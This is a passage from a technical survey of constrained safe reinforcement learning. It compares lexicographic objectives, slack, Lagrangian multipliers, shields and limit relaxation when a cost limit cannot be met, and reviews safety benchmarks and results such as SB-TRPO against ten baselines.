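The axioms rule out a single real-valued score, and this score is not real-valued because it includes minus infinity. The set of acceptable actions also depends on values learned in one environment, so the score does not carry over to others. In effect, the method is a shield that relies on learned values instead of a verified model. In a navigation test, an agent that had learned to avoid an obstacle learned to reach a goal without any collisions. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ on the scale of the learned values, which Rietz and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate.

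If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can apply the filters exactly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this, with minimizing the highest single cost in a run as the first objective. The state has to include the highest cost so far, because a step that costs 3 doesn't change the maximum if the agent has already incurred a cost of 5.

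*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns only from recorded data, so the agent does not have to try unsafe actions itself. It alternates between updates that reduce cost and updates that raise reward, and it can rank several costs, such as collisions before speeding. However, the reward updates use a multiplier and a fixed cost limit, so the problem they solve is a CMDP. With a limit of 0.05 in the three-route example, the solution would be the mixture of A and C, not A. The results fit this reading, since on two groups of simulated robot tasks the policies used an average of 65 and 50 per cent of the permitted cost, while another method, which earned less reward, used 14 and 1 per cent.

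Yang and colleagues also derive that the amount of data the method needs for an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows as $1/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. But they bound the cost of the policy that results from minimising cost and the return of the policy that results from maximising reward, so the theorem does not show that the final policy's cost stays near the limit.

### How often reward gets to count

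The main objection to strict priority is that exact ties in safety are rare, so the agent may ignore reward almost everywhere. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $x$ and has an accident with probability $x^2$. The lexicographic solution is $x = 0$, so the robot never moves. At a speed of 0.01 its accident probability would be only 0.0001, but under strict priority no reward can compensate for even that small increase in risk.

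Noise causes a similar problem when two options are equally safe. Suppose a fourth route has the same accident probability as A, 0.01, but a higher reward of 8. The robot should take it. But if the robot estimates both probabilities from 10,000 runs each, the two accident counts will be equal only about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise chance decides which route looks safer, so the robot picks the better route only slightly more than half the time. More data makes the estimates more accurate but exact ties rarer. With a million runs each, the counts are equal only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

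The objection is weaker when an agent can avoid harm completely. A drone far from any building can turn left or right and still be certain to avoid a crash later, so the lowest achievable risk after either action is exactly zero. Such ties may occur in most of the state space, and an agent that knows the safe set can pursue reward freely within it. If the agent estimates risk with a neural network, its estimates for these actions will still differ slightly, so it needs some tolerance even there.

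### Slack and its price

The usual response is to allow slack, a set loss on a higher-ranked objective that is accepted to improve a lower-ranked one. Slack is relative to the best achievable result, such as a journey at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest one, whereas a threshold might be a journey time of 30 minutes. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built slack into a planning algorithm and tested it on semi-autonomous driving. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extended the model to agents that cannot observe the full state.

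For the three routes, the result depends on whether slack applies to each route or to the policy as a whole.

| Slack on accident probability | Slack for each route | Reward | Slack for the whole policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 4 | always A | 4 |
| 0.02 | A | 4 | A with probability 7/9, C with 2/9 | 5.33 |
| 0.04 | B | 6 | A with probability 5/9, C with 4/9 | 6.67 |
| 0.09 | C | 10 | always C | 10 |

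With a slack of 0.04, the filter on individual routes keeps A and B, and the robot takes B. Slack applied to the whole policy permits any mixture of routes with an accident probability of at most 0.05, so the problem is the same as the earlier CMDP.

Slack requires choosing a number, which the lexicographic objective was meant to avoid. Within the slack, any gain in reward outweighs any difference in safety. With a slack of 0.04, the robot would take B even if it earned only 4.01, accepting five times the accident probability for 0.01 more reward.

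Slack also breaks the consistency that the axioms provide. Suppose the robot compares routes in pairs, treats accident probabilities that differ by at most 0.05 as equal, and then chooses by reward. It prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, because the probabilities for A and C differ by 0.09. To avoid such cycles, the algorithms measure slack from the safest option, but the choice then depends on options that the agent does not use. With a slack of 0.05, the robot takes B. If route A closes, B becomes the safest route and C falls within the slack, so the robot switches to C and doubles its accident probability.

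Slack at each step accumulates in longer tasks. To keep the total loss below 0.04 with a discount factor of 0.99, the slack at each step can be at most 0.0004. Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray and colleagues' guarantee requires slack values generally too small to express what users want. They add that other researchers found larger values useful in practice, though without the guarantee.

However, slack has to be larger than the estimation error, or noise can make equally safe actions appear to differ in safety. At an accident probability of 0.01, reducing the standard error of the difference between two actions to 0.0004 takes about 124,000 runs per action. A designer with less data has to choose between slack that may add up to a large risk and slack too small for reward to reliably affect which action is chosen.

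### When the formulations agree

A lexicographic objective is equivalent to a CMDP whose cost limit is the lowest achievable expected cost, but nobody has to know that limit in advance.

Tercan and Prabhu show how to solve a lexicographic problem with thresholds as a series of CMDPs, adding one requirement at a time in order of importance until no policy meets them all. Conversely, *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues for converting a CMDP into a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack.

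If zero risk is achievable, three of the formulations select the same policies. Suppose the agent starts in the safe set and incurs a positive cost in unsafe states and no cost elsewhere. Then:

- A CMDP with a limit of zero permits exactly the policies that are certain never to enter an unsafe state.
- These are also the policies with the lowest expected cost, so a lexicographic objective chooses among the same ones.
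- A shield that allows every action certain to keep the agent in the safe set permits the same behaviour.

All three then select the policy with the highest return from the same set. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate part of this with a path-planning problem in which a zero limit and a lexicographic objective give the same path around an unsafe region.

If the robot had a fourth route with no risk and a reward of 3, it would take that route under a zero limit, a strict shield or a lexicographic objective. It would also take it under a fixed penalty above 100, since the new route then scores higher than A.

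The three formulations agree only when knowledge is exact. A shield with an overly cautious model may block actions that a zero cost limit and a lexicographic objective allow. If the agent estimates cost from a finite number of runs, it may treat a rare accident as impossible, and a zero limit or a lexicographic objective would then allow actions that can cause it.

Even with exact knowledge, a fixed penalty can give a different result from the other methods. In the speed example, a zero limit, a strict shield and a lexicographic objective all give a speed of 0. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the robot maximises $x - \lambda x^2$, and for any $\lambda$ above 0.5 its best speed is $1/(2\lambda)$. A penalty of 50 gives a speed of 0.01 and a penalty of 5,000 gives 0.0001, but no finite penalty brings the robot to a stop.

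## What each formulation does when the constraint cannot be met

A constrained problem has no solution if no policy meets the limit, but the agent still has to act. Its behavior then depends on the formulation, and sometimes on details of the program that the designer never thought about.

### Why a limit may be out of reach

A constraint may be impossible to meet because the limit is too strict. In the three-route example, no policy can meet a limit of 0.005, because the safest route has an accident probability of 0.01. The limit may also have been reachable at the start, but the agent is now in a state from which failure is unavoidable. Finally, a suitable policy may exist that training has not found. The measured cost stays above the limit in all three cases, but the designer has to change the limit in the first, reduce the damage in the second and improve the training in the third.

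Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish infeasible states from infeasible policies in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A state is infeasible if no policy satisfies the constraint from there. A policy is infeasible in a state if it breaks the constraint from there, even if another policy would not. Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can decelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared. From a speed of $v$ metres per second, it needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20 metres. If the obstacle is only 15 metres away, a crash is certain, but full braking halves the impact speed to 10 metres per second.

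Yang and colleagues also trained policies for this task. After 10 training iterations, the policy was safe from only a small set of states and crashed from many fast starts. After 10,000 iterations, that set was close to the largest possible. The early crashes from states inside the largest possible set were failures of learning, since a safe policy existed for those states.

A badly designed constraint can cause trouble too. Many controllers check only a few steps ahead. Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy passes the current check, and endlessly feasible if all later checks can also be passed, whichever permitted actions the agent takes. The car 15 metres from the obstacle passes a check that covers the next 0.2 seconds, because it travels only about 4 metres in that time, but it needs 20 metres to stop. A constraint can also be too strict. At 20 metres per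 second, a required distance of $v^2/2$ is 200 metres, ten times what the car needs.

### Multipliers that grow without end

Let $c_{\min}$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. If the limit $d$ is below it, every policy exceeds the limit by at least $c_{\min}-d$. Each round of the Lagrangian loop then raises the multiplier by at least that amount times the step size $\eta$, so after $k$ rounds

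$$\lambda_k \ge \lambda_0 + k\,\eta\,(c_{\min}-d).$$

Slater's condition fails, so the earlier cap on the optimal multiplier does not apply. For the three routes with a limit of 0.005, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \max\{\,4-0.005\lambda,\;\; 6-0.045\lambda,\;\; 10-0.095\lambda\,\}.$$

All three terms decrease without bound as $\lambda$ grows, so the dual problem has no minimum. This matches Paternain and colleagues' convention of assigning a value of minus infinity to a problem whose constraints no policy can satisfy.

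The dual function can also prove that a limit cannot be met. The return of a permitted policy can never exceed $g(\lambda)$, and every policy in the example earns at least 4. $g(\lambda)$ drops below 4 at a multiplier of about 63, so no permitted policy exists. But the proof requires the best policy for that multiplier. If training has found only a poor one, the calculated value is too low and may falsely suggest that the limit cannot be met.

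With a step size of 100, the robot first takes route C, and the multiplier rises by 9.5 per round. After eight rounds the multiplier reaches 76, and the robot switches to route A for the rest of the 1,000 rounds. Route A still exceeds the limit by 0.005, so the multiplier keeps rising, though more slowly, by 0.5 per round, and ends at 572.

Neural networks train less well when the multiplier is large. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes a milder version of the problem, in which the constraint is a minimum level of task success. The agent has to learn the task before it can meet the constraint, so the multiplier grows early in training even if the constraint is feasible. Methods that train a policy network alongside a value network are especially sensitive to large values and swings in the multiplier.

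To address this, the paper reweights the two objectives so that their combination stays bounded. This prevents very large updates, but when the limit cannot be met, it leaves almost no weight on reward. For example, dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives reward a weight of less than 0.2 per cent when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 572.

A large multiplier also persists after its cause is removed. Suppose the designer notices the mistake after 1,000 rounds and raises the limit to 0.05. Route A is 0.04 below the new limit, so the multiplier falls by 4 per round, and the robot needs another 127 rounds before it tries C again. Capping the multiplier avoids this delay, but a multiplier that reaches its cap acts as a fixed penalty. With a cap of 50, the robot would take C forever.

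When a feasible policy exists but training starts from an infeasible one, better updates can help training reach feasibility. *CSPO* scales each correction according to how sensitive the constraint is to the policy's parameters. This is meant to bring the policy back to the feasible region without overshooting, and with less loss of reward.

### A multiplier for every state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use the growth of multipliers to identify infeasible states. Their method sets a limit on the expected cost $v_C(s)$ from each feasible starting state $s$, and a neural network computes a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The size of the multiplier indicates the state's condition:

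| $\lambda(s)$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| zero | the policy meets the limit with room to spare |
| positive and finite | the policy is exactly at the limit |
| growing without end | no policy can meet the limit from this state |

The last row holds because $v_C(s)-d$ is positive under every policy in an infeasible state, so every update raises the multiplier. Strictly, this requires each state to have its own independent multiplier. If a network represents the multipliers, an update for one state also changes those of others.

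A multiplier rises for as long as the current policy breaks the limit, even if a better policy could meet it. A large value in a given state may therefore mean either that no policy can meet the limit from that state or that the agent has not yet learned how to.

Zhang and colleagues describe two errors that networks add. The network may assign large multipliers to safe states near a hazard. When the policy changes and visits different states, the network may also forget the multipliers of states that are still dangerous. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty and train the network towards a calculated target,

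$$\max\{0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\},$$

where $\rho$ is the penalty weight and $F(s)$ is positive if the policy will enter an unsafe state from $s$. This is meant to reduce oscillation. In an infeasible state $F(s)$ is always positive, so the target still rises every round.

A multiplier cannot reach infinity in practice, so Ma and colleagues treated values above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose from the scale of the rewards and costs. In one simulated episode, a robot had to press a button among moving blocks. When the blocks came close, the multiplier exceeded the threshold, and the robot turned and waited. Once the blocks moved away, the multiplier fell and the robot drove around the remaining obstacles to its goal. Because the robot escaped, the episode is weak evidence that the state was truly infeasible when the blocks were close, but waiting was sensible either way.

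In two simulated tasks, Ma and colleagues counted how many of 100 test episodes had unsafe actions in more than 10 per cent of steps.

| Method | Button task: dangerous episodes | Return | Driving task: dangerous episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 3 | 17.1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| CPO | 73 | 25.7 | 77 | 18.6 |
| Lagrangian loop with TRPO | 52 | 18.8 | 69 | 12.5 |
| Lagrangian loop with PPO | 66 | 20.5 | 47 | 11.0 |

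Feasible Actor-Critic was much safer than the other methods but earned the least reward in both tasks. The other methods limit only the average cost, and some exceeded even that limit.

Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that, under certain assumptions, limits for every state allow at least as much reward as a limit on the average. In another theorem, they state that if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the per-state limits also meets the average limit. The best return under the per-state limits then cannot be higher, so the first claim can hold only when the two best returns are equal.

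### Recovery steps, empty menus and silent penalties

If no policy can meet the limit, every CPO update, calculated exactly, would be a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward. In the three-route example, the robot's policy would converge to always taking A. If a fourth route had the same risk as A and a reward of 8, CPO's updates would not favor it over A, but the ideal update of Wagner and colleagues would find it.

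Sampling errors make CPO's behaviour less predictable. If a robot always takes A, about 37 per cent of batches of 100 runs will contain no accidents. From such a batch, CPO would estimate a cost of zero, treat the limit of 0.005 as met and optimise for reward until new accidents appear in the data.

When no available action satisfies the constraint, a strict shield blocks them all. The designer has to specify a fallback for this case, or the program may stop with an error. Doing nothing is not always a safe fallback, since a drone that cuts its engines in mid-air will fall.

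Probabilistic shields have a similar gap. Heck and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the limit. If none does, their optimistic shield would replace every proposal with the safest action, A. In PROSH, the formula for blending in the safest action would give A a weight of about 1.06 when the robot proposes C. The weight is a probability, so the program would have to cap it at 1, and the robot would again take A.

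A lexicographic agent takes the least risk available, so an impossible limit does not affect it. The designer can compare the lowest accident probability the agent finds with the acceptable level.

With a fixed penalty, the agent keeps trading risk for reward at the same rate. The limit does not appear in its objective, so nothing during training indicates that it cannot be met. The table shows what happens in the three-route example with a limit of 0.005, assuming exact calculations.

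| Formulation | Behaviour | Accident probability | Reward | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 50 | always C | 0.10 | 10 | none |
| Lagrange multiplier | always A from the ninth round | 0.01 | 4 | multiplier rises every round |
| CPO | approaches always A | 0.01 | 4 | every update is a recovery step |
| Strict shield | undefined without a fallback | – | – | no allowed action |
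| Lexicographic objective | always A | 0.01 | 4 | lowest risk found is above 0.005 |

A penalty of 100 would also make the robot take A, but again without any sign that the requirement had failed.

When failure is certain, the definition of cost matters more than the formulation. Suppose the car 15 metres from the obstacle incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 for a crash at any speed. Every policy then has the same cost, so only reward affects the choice. In Yang and colleagues' task, the reward falls with the square of the braking force, so a penalty, a multiplier and a lexicographic objective would all make the car hit the obstacle without braking. A cost that grows with impact speed would make the car brake if that cost has a high enough weight or strict priority.

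Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training with two objectives. In feasible states the policy maximises reward, and in infeasible states it minimises a measure of how badly it will break the constraint. In the braking task, this measure is how far past the obstacle the car would travel before stopping.

### Relaxing the limit at a price

If a limit is impossible, a program can look for a better one during training. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which relaxes requirements in other kinds of machine learning at a cost set by the user. With $u$ for the increase in the limit and $h(u)$ for its price, the problem becomes

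$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\; J_R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d + u.$$

The limit rises until relaxing it slightly more would add as much penalty as reward. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium, and the multiplier there equals the slope of the penalty.

In the three-route example, raising the limit by a small amount $u$ adds about $66.7u$ to the return once the limit is above 0.01. Suppose the original limit is 0.005 and the penalty for raising it by $u$ is $1{,}000u^2$. The penalty's slope, $2{,}000u$, reaches 66.7 at $u \approx 0.033$, so the new limit is about 0.038. The robot then takes C in about 31 per cent of runs and A in the rest, for an average return of about 5.89.

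The new limit is almost four times the lowest achievable risk because the method also relaxes limits to gain reward, even when they are feasible. With the same penalty for relaxation, it would raise a limit of 0.05 to about 0.083. To relax the limit of 0.005 only as far as necessary, the designer would need a penalty of at least about $6{,}670u^2$.

The shape of the penalty matters too. With a linear penalty $pu$, the robot always takes C if $p$ is below 66.7 and always takes A if $p$ is above it, exactly as with a fixed penalty. With a curved penalty, the robot can choose a mixture.

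Ding and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero and the multipliers are bounded if some policy strictly satisfies some relaxed limit. This condition is easier to satisfy than Slater's condition for the original limit. For finite MDPs, they give one algorithm whose average performance converges and another whose final policy also converges. Because they measure violations in these theorems against the relaxed limits, a violation near zero does not show whether the policy meets the original limits.

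One experiment used a larger version of the earlier task in which an agent divides its time between a base and two regions. The agent could not meet the minimum times for both regions. Without relaxation, it neglected the base, the only area that earned reward. When the minimums could be relaxed, it divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. A higher penalty for relaxing them led to less relaxation.

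*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes constraints only during training and aims to satisfy the full set by the end. In its tests, the resulting policies received much higher reward in deployment than policies trained under the strict constraints throughout. Relaxing the constraints helps when strict limits prevent an agent from finding a good feasible policy. The method requires that violations during training be acceptable, and it does not help when no policy can satisfy the full set of constraints.

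### Slack variables, backup policies and handing over

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. If no plan satisfies all the constraints, the planner returns no action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) prevents this with slack variables. For each future step $k$, it replaces a constraint $h(x_k) \le 0$ with

$$h(x_k) \le \sigma_k, \qquad \sigma_k \ge 0,$$

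and adds a penalty proportional to $\sigma_k$ to the planner's cost. Unlike the slack in a lexicographic objective, $\sigma_k$ measures how far a plan breaks a constraint. With a large enough penalty, the planner uses slack only if it has to.

Constraints that involve only the actions can stay strict. The car's brakes cannot exceed their maximum force, so the planner relaxes the required distance. For the car 15 metres from the obstacle, a high penalty on slack makes the planner brake fully. The car still crashes, and the paper acknowledges that the relaxation only keeps the planner's problem solvable.

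Some shields use a backup policy to return to safety, and this policy can also take over when no safe action exists. A backup policy trained to minimise risk would take route A. The designer gives up reward whenever the backup is in control, and an impossible limit would leave the backup in control permanently. A backup trained to recover may also be unsuitable when recovery is impossible, unless it was also trained to reduce the damage.

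Giving the robot the option to stop can make an otherwise impossible limit feasible. Suppose the robot can again choose to stay where it is, with no risk and no reward. Under a limit of 0.005, the best policy is to take A half the time and stay put otherwise, which earns 2 on average. A strict shield or a lexicographic objective makes the robot stay put every time.

Handing control to a person works only if the person has enough time to act. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres before the driver brakes and another 20 while braking, so the car has to hand over at least 50 metres from the obstacle. It could stop by itself from 20 metres. The person may also make mistakes. If a handover has an accident probability of 0.02, it cannot help a robot meet a limit of 0.005.

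### When several constraints conflict

Two limits can each be feasible alone but infeasible together. Suppose the robot arrives late with probability 0.10 on route A, 0.08 on B and 0.01 on C, and the designer wants both the accident probability and the late probability to be at most 0.02. Always taking A meets the accident limit, and always taking C meets the lateness limit. But the two probabilities add up to at least 0.11 on every route, so no policy can meet both limits.

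With one multiplier per limit, the robot switches between A and C. It takes A when the accident multiplier exceeds the lateness multiplier by more than 66.7, and C when the difference is smaller. The difference therefore stays near 66.7 while both multipliers grow without end at the same average rate. Each multiplier's growth rate is its step size times the average excess over its limit. With equal step sizes, the robot exceeds both limits by 0.035 on average. If the accident multiplier's step size is nine times the lateness multiplier's, the average excess is 0.007 for accidents and 0.063 for lateness.

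A setting normally chosen to keep training stable thus determines how the robot trades off accidents against delays. Changing the units of one cost has a similar effect.

A ranking settles the conflict explicitly. If accidents come first, the robot meets the accident limit, then reduces lateness as far as that limit allows, and considers reward last.

| Rule | Accident probability | Late probability | Reward |
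|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, equal step sizes | 0.055 | 0.055 | 7.00 |
| Multipliers, accident step size nine times larger | 0.027 | 0.083 | 5.13 |
| Relaxation at a price of $1{,}000u^2$ for each limit | 0.072 | 0.038 | 8.11 |
| Accident limit ranked first | 0.020 | 0.090 | 4.67 |
| Lateness limit ranked first | 0.090 | 0.020 | 9.33 |

The figures for multipliers are averages over many rounds. The penalties for relaxing constraints are also explicit, but reward affects the result too. Equal penalties lead to more accidents than late arrivals because C gets more reward.

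A shield can also use a ranking. If its rules together forbid every action, it can drop the lowest-ranked rule and check again. The designer must decide in advance which rule the agent should break first.

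## Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and the scores of constrained methods

Researchers mostly compare constrained methods on simulated robots, which can crash repeatedly during training without damage. Which methods look safe depends partly on the tasks, the cost limit and how researchers count violations.

### What the test suites ask of an agent

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three simulated robots and three tasks: reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a goal. Each robot earned reward for progress and incurred cost for touching hazards. By 2022, Safety Gym had become one of the most popular benchmarks in the field, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*.

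*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite after support ended for a software package the suite relied on. Its obstacles include hazardous areas on the floor, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects. In the new circle task, a robot earns reward for going round a circle but must not cross a boundary. In the velocity tasks, it must run fast without exceeding a speed limit.

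The same release includes SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. For each task, it reports reward as a multiple of the reward from PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. It also reports cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value up to 1 counts as safe. With a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the Lagrangian loop, met the limit on 14 of the 20 easier navigation tasks in the results table, and CPO met it on 8.

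A constrained method can earn more reward than PPO. On one pushing task, a constrained method earned 5.3 times as much while staying within the limit, so PPO must have learned that task badly.

Bullet Safety Gym offers similar tasks with shorter episodes, runs on a different physics engine, and adds robots such as a ball and a drone. Both suites supply tasks for DSRL, a collection of recorded data for agents that learn without acting. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its format, which lists the observation, action, reward and cost at every step. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DSRL covers 38 tasks, including some from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

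DSRL tests each method with three random seeds, meaning three training runs that differ only in their random numbers, and with three cost limits per task. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the usual convention that the best method is the one with the highest reward among those under the limit, regardless of how far under it each method is.

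None of these suites comes with the kind of model that a shield needs. Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, to provide one. Slippery tiles can push the agent sideways, an action may repeat by accident, and other agents may patrol or chase it. The software generates a matching model of each world, so a designer can compute a shield without writing the model by hand. In two demonstrations, Pranger and Könighofer plotted reward and violations throughout training, averaged over five runs. The tool stores every state separately, which limits it to small worlds.

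*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine planning, scheduling and control problems relevant to energy systems, manufacturing and supply chains, rather than robot tasks. Existing algorithms handled some of them and failed on others.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs its simulation on graphics processors, which makes it 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium at peak. The suite has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. In another, a spider-like robot has to walk while keeping certain legs off the ground, and the number of those legs rises by one at each level. Some cost functions are graded, so they return a higher value for stepping deep into a hazard than for grazing its edge.

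### What a cost limit of 25 means

Most comparisons on Safety-Gymnasium use a cost limit of 25 per episode. Navigation episodes last 1,000 steps and touching a hazard typically costs 1 per step, so the limit allows contact for 2.5 per cent of the episode. Because cost depends on contact time, a robot that touches 25 hazards for one step each has the same cost as one that stays in a single hazard for 25 steps.

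How strict a fixed cost limit is depends on the length of the episode. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a limit of 25 for Safety-Gymnasium, the velocity tasks and Bullet Safety Gym, although their episode lengths differ. In a 500-step episode, 25 unsafe steps are 5 per cent of the total.

Benchmarks usually report total undiscounted cost, whereas many theorems about constrained methods concern discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that incurs cost at a steady rate and exactly meets a discounted limit of 25 has an undiscounted cost of about 250 over 1,000 steps. A proof that a policy meets the discounted limit therefore does not guarantee a passing score.

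Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy that meets it can still have a cost of 100 or more in up to a quarter of its episodes.

Wagner and colleagues object to limits above zero when any violation would be catastrophic, because using a limit of 25 then confuses the requirement with a setting researchers adjust to make training work.

### SB-TRPO and ten other methods with a limit of zero

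Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO, which requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update, with zero cost as the target. They used five navigation tasks at level 2, which has the most hazards, and two velocity tasks. They took the ten baselines from SafePO and set their cost limits to zero. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and the scores are averages over the last 50 episodes of training.

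Two measures replace average cost and reward. Safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives safe reward first and safety probability second for three of the tasks.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | partial cost reduction | 7.5 / 0.99 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 48 / 0.98 |
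| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 7.5 / 0.86 | 1.3 / 0.47 | 18 / 0.57 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 11 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.3 / 0.33 |
| RCPO | slow multiplier | 10 / 0.90 | -0.01 / 0.85 | 7.0 / 0.67 |
| CPPO-PID | PID multiplier | 0.96 / 0.91 | -1.8 / 0.81 | -0.3 / 0.95 |
| P3O | rising weight with a cap | 7.1 / 0.94 | -0.02 / 0.64 | 94 / 0.88 |
| CPO | trust region | 0.96 / 0.99 | -1.3 / 0.86 | -3.8 / 0.99 |
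| C-TRPO | trust region of safe policies | 0.54 / 0.97 | -2.2 / 0.88 | -18 / 0.97 |
| PCPO | projection | 11 / 0.89 | -1.3 / 0.81 | 5 / 0.13 |
| FOCOPS | projection | 8.1 / 0.96 | 2.2 / 0.34 | 15 / 0.88 |
| CUP | projection | 7.1 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.15 | 34 / 0.90 |

CPO and C-TRPO produced the clearest examples of safe but useless policies. In Point Goal, both avoided violations in more than 85 per cent of episodes but had negative rewards. The reward in this task depends partly on movement towards or away from the goal, so a negative total means that the robot lost more by moving away than it gained. Videos of other tasks showed similar behaviour. The robots drove back and forth near the centre in Car Circle, kept away from the area with the goal and the hazards in Car Goal, and sometimes swam backwards or stayed where they were in Swimmer Velocity.

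Counting all episodes in Point Goal, FOCOPS and CUP earned average rewards of 6.5 and 7.2, compared with 2.4 for SB-TRPO. However, they had safety violations in 66 and 85 per cent of episodes, and their average costs were 88 and 110.

Among the methods that were safe at least half the time, SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward in Point Goal, Car Goal and both pushing tasks. In Swimmer Velocity, P3O had about twice the reward of SB-TRPO, though with more violations. SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS were all safe in essentially every episode of Hopper Velocity. CPO and FOCOPS had slightly higher safe rewards there (880 and 970, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO), but these differences are small relative to the variation between seeds.

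Even SB-TRPO, the winning method, would be a poor choice for a dangerous machine. Its average cost in Point Goal was 18, below the customary limit of 25, but almost a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56.

The safe reward measure also has a flaw when returns are negative. A policy that earns -2 in every episode has a safe reward of -2 if it never breaks a rule, but -1 if it breaks a rule in half of the episodes. The ranking among the worst performers therefore means little, although this does not affect the comparison between methods with positive returns.

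How much of SB-TRPO's advantage comes from setting the baselines' limit to zero? Wagner and colleagues also ran four of them with a limit of 15:

| Method | Limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | – | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.33 / 0.79 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| CPO | 0 | 0.96 / 0.99 | -1.2 / 0.77 | -1.3 / 0.86 |
| CPO | 15 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.69 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.54 / 0.97 | -1.4 / 0.83 | -2.2 / 0.88 |
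| C-TRPO | 15 | 11 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 1.2 / 0.66 |
| RCPO | 0 | 10 / 0.90 | -0.48 / 0.84 | -0.01 / 0.85 |
| RCPO | 15 | 9.4 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 1.0 / 0.71 |

They conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the baselines became less safe without gaining much reward. That is true of TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO but not of CPO or C-TRPO, whose safe rewards in Car Circle rose from below 1 to 8.3 and 11. In Point Goal, C-TRPO and RCPO came close to SB-TRPO on both measures once the limit was above zero. SB-TRPO was still clearly safer in Car Circle and Point Push. The experiment is good evidence that most existing methods handle a limit of exactly zero badly, but weaker evidence that SB-TRPO is better when each baseline has the limit that suits it.

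### Average cost and the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* and published the distribution of its costs. One task was SafetyCarReach from Bullet Safety Gym, in which a car has 500 steps to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. The cost limit was 25, and they tested six trained policies for 200 episodes each.

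PPO-Lagrangian's cost exceeded the limit of 25 in 20.8 per cent of episodes and exceeded 100 in 13.2 per cent. The mean cost was 36.1, and all six policies had a mean above the limit, so the method failed even the constraint on average cost.

The mean cost of 36.1 exceeded the limit because of the worst episodes. Episodes with a cost above 100 made up 13.2 per cent of the total, so they contributed at least 13.2 to the mean. If their cost had been zero, the mean would have been at most 22.9, which is within the limit. The car usually drives safely but occasionally does very badly, whereas a designer who looked only at the mean might expect it to be slightly unsafe all the time.

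A mean cost within the limit can hide the same pattern. In a MetaDrive task of medium difficulty, one PPO-Lagrangian policy had a mean cost of 17.0, within the limit of 25, but three of its 50 test episodes had a cost above 100. With only 50 episodes, the true share of such episodes could be from about 1 to 17 per cent. The other four policies trained for this task far exceeded the limit, with mean costs between 193 and 255.

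A policy can also keep its cost low by doing nothing. Tetteh and Fleming tested several methods on a Safety-Gymnasium racing task whose track has seven stages. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed a single stage. The groups of policies with lower average costs had mostly just driven less, and the correlation between average cost and distance driven across groups was 0.98.

### How far to trust the scores

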